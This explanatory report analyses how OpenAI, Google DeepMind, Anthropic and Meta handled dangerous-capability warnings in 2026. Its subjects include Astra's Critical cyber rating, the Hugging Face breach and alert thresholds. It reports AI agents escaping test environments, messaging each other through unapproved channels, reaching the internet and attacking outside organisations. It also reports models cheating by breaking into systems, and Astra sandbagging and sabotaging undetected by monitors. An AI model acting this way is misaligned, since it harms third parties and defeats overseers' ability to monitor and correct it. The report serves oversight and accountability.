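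OpenAI said it was moving Astra into isolated test environments, limiting the model's access to networks and tools, and guarding it more closely against theft. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet these controls, and said it would have government agencies and some AI safety organisations help test the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official who said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the release.

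OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) described two more stoppages. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tried smaller ones. Much of the work on Astra was still waiting to move to more secure systems, and safety research was due to move first. Staff now had to pause any activity that set off the most serious kind of alarm unless they could dismiss the alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed for whatever it monitored.

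OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. It confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September and released the model to the public on 3 September. At first, only a small group of testers could use the most advanced cyber functions. OpenAI planned to give more defenders access through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

### How much the trigger achieved

The framework gives OpenAI duties when a model "reaches" Critical, but lets the company judge how certain it must be that this has happened. OpenAI chose to act when it could not rule the rating out. If it had waited until it was convinced, it would have acted on 1 September, 26 days later, and Astra would have spent most of August under weaker controls. It probably helped that OpenAI could limit the pause to work that was not secure enough.

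The two-week training pause is harder to attribute to this trigger. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls it the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety concerns. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face breach, in which other OpenAI models had attacked an outside company. But in September OpenAI wrote that the pause came after that breach and was meant to secure its training systems. The dates fit the September account better. OpenAI described the two-week pause in the past tense on 18 August, only 12 days after its conclusion about Astra, so the pause had probably begun before that conclusion. The trigger did lead OpenAI to stop insecure work on Astra and delay the release, but the training pause seems to have been mostly a response to the breach.

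Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt is also debatable. Fortune reads the framework as a commitment to pause development at Critical, yet some Astra training and testing continued throughout. OpenAI could answer that it had not yet confirmed the rating, or that it had specified the necessary controls by the time it announced its conclusion. Both answers are reasonable, but outsiders cannot check the second because OpenAI had published no Critical standard to compare the controls with. On 1 September, OpenAI declared Astra's safeguards good enough "for release under our Preparedness Framework", although the framework still did not specify what safeguards a Critical model needed. OpenAI had therefore decided what counted as adequate protection while preparing the release.

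### The missing replacement

OpenAI promised on 18 August to revise the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the work had begun. No new version seems to have appeared by early December. The April 2025 text therefore remains the official policy, even though OpenAI expected to update it before having a Critical model. A separate framework on legal requirements, which OpenAI (2026) published in May, left that text in place as the foundation.

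The company has described parts of what might replace it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, detailed arguments from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework to codify such practices. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, described the company's current methods, including sealed environments during research and tests of a model's alignment before internal deployment.

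The September proposal could matter most, because it would change the default. Under the 2025 text, training continues until someone finds that a model may have reached Critical. If OpenAI adopted the proposal as a binding rule, each large training run would have to wait until someone had explained in writing why it was safe. The rule would still need to specify who judges that explanation, and whether a chief executive in a hurry could proceed with a weak one.

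### OpenAI's case for release

OpenAI based the Critical rating on tests and on experts' work with the model. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark for exploiting known flaws, but some of the answers may have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, and found two previously unknown flaws during the test. In the experts' assessments, it also broke into a well-protected browser and operating system.

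The argument for releasing such a model was that defenders should be able to find flaws before attackers do, and that safeguards would keep attackers from using it the same way. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the models into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. Because about one in twelve attempts still got past Astra's refusals, OpenAI set stricter limits for suspicious accounts and added separate programs to screen for misuse.

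A model might also attack something without being asked to. OpenAI gave both models very hard or impossible tasks and left them a chance to cheat by breaking into the surrounding systems. Sol attempted this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date.

On the day of the release, OpenAI published part of the evidence against releasing Astra. Its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI stressed that most of these results came from tests in which it had instructed the model to hide. The results still weaken the case for release,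 because the company relied on monitoring as its second line of defence. They also cast doubt on any future test that finds a dangerous ability to be absent.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested Astra before the release, and its findings are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's. AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) that Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than Sol did in simulated cyber evaluations. Both organisations ran their tests without the cyber safeguards, so the difference probably comes from the scenarios. AISI published its result on 28 September, more than three weeks after the public started using the model.

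### One company in every role

OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests, interpreted the results, decided which safeguards were enough and approved the release. Under the framework, Altman or someone he had chosen made the final decision, on the advice of the SAG, whose members OpenAI's leadership had appointed. OpenAI did not mention the SAG or the Board in its announcements between 7 August and 3 September. Both may have done their jobs thoroughly, but readers can't tell from the announcements what the SAG recommended, whether anyone dissented or whether the Board reviewed the decision.

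It is also unclear how well the staff work behind the SAG's advice is coordinated. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that at the end of July, about a week before the Astra finding, OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this. The newspaper and OpenAI mostly agree on the new arrangement, in which separate leaders handle biological and cyber risks, and OpenAI adds that they all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Astra result still reached top leadership within days, so the change did not obviously slow a warning about a single type of risk. It could do more harm when a danger spans two types, such as a model that is both good at hacking and hard to monitor.

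To OpenAI's credit, it gave its own product the worst available rating, despite some disadvantage to itself. A company determined to release Astra on schedule could have disputed the flawed benchmark for weeks and kept the model at High. But the rating was a smaller obstacle than its name suggests, because OpenAI released Astra two days after confirming the rating.

### The UK's test of the rating

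The most thorough outside check of the rating came on 1 December. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests of Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a simulated company network. Security specialists had reviewed the network's design, and AISI had not planted any way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-6 Astra also broke in every time it completed a run, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in. AISI wrote in a blog post that the result supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

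This is good evidence that OpenAI was right to act in August. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, since nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. But it closely resembles the second condition for Critical, and the testers had no stake in OpenAI's sales.

AISI's result does not show that OpenAI was right to release the model in September. AISI turned off the cyber safeguards to see what the models could do, so its test did not measure how well those safeguards protect the public. The result also came almost three months after the release. An outside body could have confirmed the rating and examined the safeguards while OpenAI was still deciding whether to release the model, but the framework calls for outside testing only if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and suitable testers are available.

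### The embedded assessors

On 12 September, after Anthropic had promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-like access". The company announced its first agreements on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organisations have different jobs:

| Organisation | What it will examine |
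|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would detect it |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and probably its monitoring |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers |

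Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's review will last six weeks, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR can set its own priorities within the run it is studying.

Apollo's terms for publication are fairly good. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes them at length. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions. Apollo may not publish what it learns from talking to an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

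Critics object mainly to the limits on access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She thinks conversations with staff matter because "they tell you what you're missing." Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but says it does not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to more employees.

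Even with full access, these assessors would probably not have changed the Astra decision. Their first assignments concern alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. Nobody has asked them to check a Capabilities Report on hacking or to advise the SAG before a release.

The assessors could still have given worried employees another route for a warning, but Apollo's terms make this difficult. If someone OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. An employee who thinks managers have ignored a result would therefore have to let OpenAI know about the conversation first. OpenAI has good reason to protect its secrets, but it could do that by controlling what the assessors publish, while letting any employee talk to them in confidence.

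## Warning signs before the OpenAI–Hugging Face breach

The Astra finding came from planned tests, and OpenAI acted on it within days. Earlier that summer, staff had come across several warnings outside planned tests, and OpenAI handled those much worse. In July 2026, OpenAI models left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Some employees had seen signs of trouble since late May.

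Most of what the public knows about these warnings comes from OpenAI. On 26 August it published a 37-page report on the breach and summarised it in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, published their own investigation the same day. But OpenAI had asked them to look only at the events of 7–13 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). That scope excluded the decisions staff made in May and June.

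### Who knew what, and when

Around 26 May, an internal OpenAI team saw an AI agent (a model working through a task on its own) using an unapproved channel to exchange messages with other agents. It also saw agents reach the internet when they were not supposed to. WIRED reported that this finding apparently never reached the leaders responsible for safety and security. Nobody decided to stop the work, so it continued. When WIRED asked why the finding had not reached those leaders, a spokesperson said only that, in hindsight, OpenAI could have responded earlier.

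On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Responders traced it to the agents' messages, and on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. The test had continued in May too, but this time someone had considered stopping it. The on-call staff also knew more than the May team, because they had an alert and knew its source. It isn't clear whether they knew about the earlier sighting.

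The agents' activity then overloaded an internal service, which failed on 4 July. An alert followed on 5 July, and WIRED notes that OpenAI has not explained the one-day delay. This warning got further than the others. CyberScoop (2026) reports that OpenAI opened a security incident, took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July.

On 6 July the leaders handling the incident still did not know that the agents were communicating. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, later wrote that their theory that day was "wildly different from what we know now". They were repairing a broken service, and testing resumed once it worked again. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet and exchanging messages.

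The main intrusion at Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and went to the police before knowing who was responsible. Hugging Face told the public on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, asking whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have suspected its own models yet, and its tests were still running.

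Another internal alert came on 19 July, and this time staff began stopping the test runs. They connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI announced this on 21 July. Hugging Face had waited roughly ten days to learn who had broken in, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the July alert, but OpenAI did not mention the warnings from May and June. It mentioned the SAG only in an update a week later, as one of the bodies that would go over the findings once the review was complete. OpenAI has published nothing to suggest that any of the earlier warnings reached the SAG.

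### A missing trigger or a bad decision

One explanation is that staff had no trigger for escalating what they saw. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* centres on tests before a release, but a research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the intrusion. The company had an incident response plan, but in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI writes that it first understood the breach mainly as a security problem, and only later as a case of models resorting to forbidden methods to solve hard tasks. Someone who noticed agents leaving each other messages in May might reasonably have wondered whether this was a security matter, a safety matter or just a curiosity.

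OpenAI's planned changes support this explanation. The company has promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. This suggests that the old rules were unclear on all of these points. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), by the security advisory firm IANS, recommends that companies define in advance when an agent's unexpected behaviour counts as an incident and what staff must then do.

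The other explanation is that staff knew enough to act and misjudged the danger. Jake Williams, one of the firm's experts, thinks the security team "very clearly knew" that agents were attacking an internal service, and calls the failure to add monitoring "nothing short of negligence". But at least some people at OpenAI treated this kind of behaviour as a reason to stop. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* mentions that, in a separate case, the company paused a pre-release model after it left its test environment.

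The lack of a clear trigger for escalation probably explains the failure in May better than the one in June. In May, the team that saw the first signs apparently had no clear duty to tell anyone, and it did not pass on what it knew. On 27 June, an alert reached the people responsible for assessing it, but they made the wrong decision. A rule about what they had to establish before letting the test continue might have prevented this. In early July, OpenAI responded to the outage but restarted the tests without finding out what the agents had been doing. This interpretation is tentative because OpenAI has not published the instructions its on-call staff were following.

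Those staff are also easy to judge too harshly. They were watching a test in which models were supposed to attack computer systems, so some alarming activity was normal. They had presumably dismissed other alerts correctly, and outsiders hear only about the ones that came before a breach. Nobody on 27 June could have known that Hugging Face would be the target two weeks later.

But they did not need to know that. OpenAI had forbidden these agents to use the internet, and its staff had seen them do it in May. That was a sign that the test environment did not work, whatever the agents did next. Putting the test on hold for a day or two would also have caused little disruption. Like the minor accidents at Wisconsin, the early warnings were a chance to find a weakness before it did serious harm.

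OpenAI accepted more blame in its summary than in the technical report it published the same day. In the report, it wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the summary, it wrote "should have", and so admitted a mistake.

### The warning that did reach the top

Neither explanation fits a warning from two employees, who emailed top executives months before the breach to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The New York Times saw the messages, and its story also ran in The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time.

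*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026) gives more of the Times's account in Chinese. The two employees said the company added no further safeguards after their emails. Other employees said Stuckey and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made many of the everyday security decisions and that Sam Altman was not deeply involved. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI takes every safety report seriously and has channels for raising concerns.

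The employees seem to have been right about the weakness. OpenAI had software to check its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on the tests that led to the breach. The company says the current version would have paged the security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate may be too optimistic, since OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from the breach.

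The executives had heard the warning and preferred to keep to the schedule, so a better route for warnings would not have helped. A rule against testing without monitoring might have helped, because the two employees would then have been reporting a policy breach instead of asking for a favour.

### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI has since adopted roughly that condition. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. When the monitoring system detects something worrying, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert gets the highest priority and pages the safety, security and research teams. If those teams cannot "conclusively determine" within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

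Under the new rule, staff who get such an alert need a sufficient reason to continue the test. On 27 June, staff let the test continue because they saw no sufficient reason to stop it. The June alert was accurate, since the agents were communicating through a channel they had made themselves, so staff could have argued that this was harmless but not that the alert was false. If the system had given the alert the highest priority, a strict reading of the new rule would have required them to pause the test.

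The deadlines seem short enough to help. If OpenAI's estimate is even roughly right, an hour would have left plenty of time to stop the tests before the models reached Hugging Face. Paging three teams at once also makes an alarm less likely to get lost as it is passed along.

The rule still leaves a lot to judgement. It applies only to the most severe alerts, so its reach depends heavily on how the software grades them. False alarms could also make responders too quick to dismiss a real one. CyberScoop says work pauses automatically when a problem is unresolved, but OpenAI's wording is that people are "expected" to pause it. The company says it eventually wants severe problems to trigger a fully automatic shutdown.

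The rule also does not cover what happened in May, when people noticed the behaviour themselves, because a person's observation does not start the 30-minute clock. OpenAI has promised escalation rules that may deal with this, but its announcements do not include them. The simplest fix would be to let any employee who sees a model break out of its limits send the same top-priority page that the software sends.

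Companies also need a standard for deciding when to restart testing. In July OpenAI resumed testing after three days because it had repaired the service, and the agents were soon misbehaving again. The company has promised to clarify who can approve a restart, but it has not said what evidence that person must see. Before testing resumes, someone should at least be able to explain why the models misbehaved.

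### Similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic found its own incidents only because OpenAI had disclosed one. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic began reviewing the records of 141,006 test runs on 23 July. It soon saw that Claude models might have reached the internet during tests, and stopped all cyber evaluations that day. By the next day it had identified three incidents in which Claude had entered the systems of real organisations, the earliest in April.

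Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. It managed to reach two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

The evidence of these incidents was in test records that nobody at Anthropic had examined closely enough, and no one there is known to have seen the incidents and dismissed them. Anthropic admits that monitoring the tests as they ran would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Once it looked, it stopped testing before confirming any incidents. That was a better default than OpenAI's in June, although the choice was also easier two days after OpenAI's announcement.

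Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its models had broken into another organisation's systems during a test. It blamed a setup error by Irregular, a company that runs cybersecurity tests for both Meta and Anthropic. Irregular said this was the same problem Anthropic had disclosed the week before, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was investigating and would publish a full retrospective.

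The date of Meta's incident and the time the company took to find it do not seem to be public. Two days after the disclosure, US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, questioning how well the company could detect such behaviour in real time and how it decides to reduce safeguards for a test.

Willison (2026) notes that Google knew in July about similar incidents with its own models but disclosed them only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked. Google said the incidents did not warrant disclosure because the model had done no harm and had stopped each time it realised that the target was real. That argument is fair for the companies whose systems the model entered, but it ignores other developers, who could have used the warning. Anthropic found three incidents of its own within three days of OpenAI's announcement, after missing the oldest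 for months.

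## Google DeepMind's alert thresholds and other companies' frameworks

OpenAI's staff saw early signs of the Hugging Face breach, but no clear rule required them to act before something went wrong. Google DeepMind's rules set an alert threshold slightly below each critical level of ability, so that a review can start before a model reaches that level. These thresholds apply only to planned tests.

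The idea dates from May 2024, when Google DeepMind (2024) promised in the framework's first version to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to be warned before a model reached a critical level. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) came out on 17 April 2026, and no later version seems to have appeared by early December.

### Where the alarm sits

Version 3.1 covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs, and models that speed up AI research or undermine human control. It uses these thresholds:

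| Threshold | What it marks | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked Capability Level | A risk of significant but not severe harm without safeguards | A risk assessment, and safeguards in proportion |
| Alert threshold | A model may reach a Critical Capability Level before its next full assessment | Closer analysis and a response plan |
| Critical Capability Level | A heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards | Stronger security, and a written safety case before release |

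Tracked levels are new in version 3.1 and exist only for CBRN weapons and for a model's stealth and awareness of its situation.

An alert threshold can combine test scores with expert opinion and other information. This makes the threshold harder for outsiders to check than the old US list of 15 pathogens and toxins, but it can catch an ability that no single test measures well.

The gap between the alert and the critical level has to cover at least the progress a model could make between assessments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scores rise by five points a month and Google assesses its models every three months. A model could pass the alert threshold the day after one assessment and be 15 points above it by the next, so a gap of less than 15 points might give no warning. If the safeguards then take two months to build, the gap has to be 25 points, and if progress is twice as fast,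 it has to be 50. Google says it may test more often or move its thresholds if progress becomes too fast for the gap. But it publishes no figures for the gap, and describes alert thresholds as only "marginally earlier" than critical levels.

### From an alert to a release

Google commits to a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. It can make an exception for low-risk releases, such as giving the model to a few trusted testers. Staff check later versions for meaningful gains and repeat the full assessment if those gains could undermine the case that the risk is acceptable.

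When a model sets off an alert, experts work out how close it is to the critical level, and Google draws up a response plan. Most plans add safeguards, but if Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, it may move the alert threshold instead. Moving the threshold is sensible if the alert came too early, but Google itself makes that judgment.

Version 3.1 of the framework does not specify who approves the response plan. Before an external release, "the appropriate governance function" must accept the remaining risk, and it must also review the safety case if the model has reached a critical level. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) identifies the Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal body, as the group that reviewed the safety evidence and made release decisions. The framework does not mention the council,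 so it isn't clear whether the council still has that role.

In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, criticised the framework's vagueness about decision-making. The author thinks the new version is an improvement overall, mainly because of the tracked levels and tighter security against insiders. But the framework's governance section leaves out who makes which decisions, who can block a release and what happens when teams disagree. Anthropic and OpenAI at least name the executives who decide. Google also refers to "escalation procedures" without describing them, so outsiders can't tell what a researcher with an alarming result has to do.

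By default, Google holds an external release until someone accepts the risk. Development and most internal use can proceed before safeguards against misuse are in place, provided Google considers the model well enough protected against theft. Models that reach the thresholds for AI research or stealth also need approval for high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research. The framework does not commit Google to halt development while a decision is pending.

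Google can also count its rivals' weaker safeguards as a reason to release a model, because the model then adds less risk. Anthropic allows the same argument, but its Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on it. Google mentions no such check.

Governments are unlikely to hear of an alert under Google's framework. Google "aims" to tell them when a model has reached a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", but it sets no deadline for doing so. An alert alone does not meet that test, nor does a model at the critical level if Google believes its safeguards are adequate. Officials might therefore learn of a dangerous capability only if Google thought its safeguards were inadequate, which would leave them less time to prepare than an earlier warning would.

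### The weapons alert of August 2025

On 1 August 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for CBRN weapons. In tests without the new safeguards, the model gave detailed technical answers and could help with some stages of some scenarios experts had developed. Google had not yet determined whether the model had reached the critical level.

Google released the model anyway. It added measures to block dangerous answers, watch for misuse and shut down abusive accounts, and relied on an internal safety case to conclude that these measures dealt with the risks it had found. Three months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) stated that further analysis had confirmed the model was below the critical level.

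The alert gave Google no lead time, because the same tests that triggered it left open whether the model had already passed the critical level the alert was supposed to precede. Google coped because it had already planned safeguards, as Anthropic had with Claude Opus 4, and because it adds safeguards whenever it cannot rule out that a model has reached a critical level. Outsiders had to take the decision on trust, because Google kept the safety case and the details of the scenarios private.

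Google then changed its definition of the critical level. In August, the definition concerned whether a model gave significant help to an attacker with few resources, substantially increasing their ability to cause mass casualties. By November, it concerned how much additional severe harm to expect. Under the new framework, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold, although it did better than Deep Think on one set of biology questions and about as well on a test of virology troubleshooting.

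There was a reasonable argument for changing the definition, since a model can know a great deal about biology without enabling a novice to use that knowledge, and Google had begun to consider early results from a trial in which novices attempted real laboratory work. But because Google changed the definition between the two models, readers cannot tell how much of the difference in results came from the models and how much from the definition. Google could have helped by also publishing Gemini 3 Pro's result under the old definition.

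### The hacking alerts

In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro became the first model to reach Google DeepMind's alert threshold for cyberattacks, and Deep Think reached it too. Google responded by adding safeguards and testing more often. The best-documented case is Gemini 3 Pro, in November.

Google tested Gemini 3 Pro on 12 hard challenges, each covering one task that an experienced security professional might do. It solved 11, whereas the Gemini 2.5 models had solved six. In two of the 11 it found an unintended shortcut, but Google's experts concluded that it could probably have solved them properly and counted them anyway. This put the model over the alert threshold.

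Google had expected this test to become too easy for its models, so it had worked with an outside company on 13 harder challenges that simulate whole attacks. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them. Google concluded that the model was below the critical level and released it with safeguards still in place.

Preparing the harder test in advance was a good use of the time that early alerts provide. A score of zero is less reassuring than it looks, though, because a model has to get through every stage of a simulated attack to score at all. Suppose an attack has four stages and a model gets ten attempts. If it succeeds at each stage 30% of the time, its chance of completing the attack at least once is

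1 − (1 − 0.3⁴)¹⁰ ≈ 0.08.

If its success rate at each stage doubles to 60%, the chance rises to about 75%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that each stage and attempt is independent. The example shows how a model could go from failing nearly all such challenges to passing most of them within a generation or two. Scoring partly completed attacks would give earlier notice.

Google DeepMind's July model card, *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), mostly relied on the assessment of an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, because Google saw no meaningful gain in the areas its framework covers. Google tested hacking again only because earlier Gemini 3 models had set off the hacking alert.

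In August, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reported that the next model had reached the alert thresholds for both hacking and CBRN weapons. Some of the experts who tried to get dangerous weapons information from it received accurate, usable answers covering every step of both scenarios they tested. Google still placed the model below the critical level because the average results were modest and the experts had to steer it explicitly to get certain details. It released the model with updated safeguards.

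In the same assessment, Google ruled out "with reasonable confidence" that the model had reached the tracked level for CBRN weapons, which is supposed to catch less serious risks than the critical level. It is odd for a model to come close to the higher level without reaching the lower one. Google may have used different scenarios for the two levels, or given more weight to what a non-expert could achieve. The GovAI critic had already complained that Google never explained how "significant" and "severe" harm differ in practice.

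### Gemini 4 Argon

Google released its next major model, Gemini 4 Argon, in stages. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 1 October that selected cyber defenders were getting the model first, through the Fairwind Program. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced general access on 13 October. Defenders therefore had a head start of about two weeks, compared with about two months for Claude Mythos Preview.

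Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. Models were automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved. Google's critical level for acceleration applies when a model "has been used" to speed up progress substantially, so the company can confirm that a model has reached this level only after the speed-up has begun. An alert therefore matters more for acceleration than for risks where testers can measure the dangerous capability directly.

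### Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI among the twelve companies whose frameworks include provisions on accountability. The list is weak evidence of how a warning would reach decision-makers inside any of them, because it also includes Google DeepMind, which does not name the people who decide.

xAI has published some evidence of how it applies its framework. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes tests for CBRN weapons, hacking and harmful manipulation, the same kinds of misuse that Google covers. Tests like these can produce a warning, but in the framework that Stelling and colleagues reviewed, xAI promised only that it "may" shut a system down.

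### A low alarm or a high one

An alert threshold set high may leave no time to prepare, while a low one will trigger alerts often, and people may come to treat them as routine.

Google shows some signs of treating its alerts as routine. The Gemini 3.7 Flash model card covers the hacking alert in one sentence, which gives no score and says that Google continues to use safeguards. This is weak evidence, because Google promised a fuller report and a brief public notice reveals little about how seriously staff took the alert. The tests of Gemini 3.6 Flash are evidence to the contrary, since the alert led to extra work on a model that Google might otherwise have approved with little scrutiny. Even so, an alert that stays on for a year is no longer very informative. Google could fix this by publishing how far each model is from the critical level, or by adding a second alert closer to it.

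The evidence against a high threshold is stronger. Deep Think reached an alert threshold and possibly the critical level in the same round of tests. In the UK AI Security Institute's network test, OpenAI's models went from no successes to success in every completed run within a single generation, so an alarm based on that test would have given no advance warning.

An alert can also fail to trigger because the model behaves differently during testing. Gemini 3.7 Flash could tell when it was in a test environment, though it could not get around the restrictions there. A model that knows it is being tested might do badly on purpose, and Google's report on Argon considers this possibility for weapons-related tests.

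On balance, companies should set alert thresholds low. At Google, an alert has meant more tests and stronger safeguards, which are far less disruptive than a halt, so the company can tolerate many false alarms. The larger danger is that it will raise a threshold because the alerts have become inconvenient. Google could guard against this by publishing and explaining every change to an alert threshold, and by having someone outside the model's development team approve it.

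## The cryptographic weaknesses reported in December 2026

The companies' frameworks mostly measure what a model can do, and a company can contain a dangerous model by restricting who uses it. That doesn't help much once the model has discovered something dangerous, because anyone who learns of the discovery can use it without the model. Anthropic and OpenAI separately faced this problem in 2026, when unreleased models they were testing found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

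Cryptography scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. Banks, hospitals and messaging services rely on it, and much of it depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. A better attack on one of those problems could endanger every system that depends on it. As with the bird flu papers, the people with this knowledge had to decide how much of it to publish.

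### From private reports to a public warning

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) traces the affair to private talks between the Trump administration and the AI companies that began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google said they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. They told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for US intelligence and helps protect the government's own secrets.

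On 2 December, the NSA and two other US cybersecurity offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA also told those who run the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, backed a faster move the same day. Edoardo Persichetti, who has done research in mathematical cryptography, called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare" in an interview for *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto).

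Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, soon confirmed that the discovery was real. Its chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called it new and valid but said it posed no immediate threat, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that the US warning referred to their findings (Anthropic, 2026).

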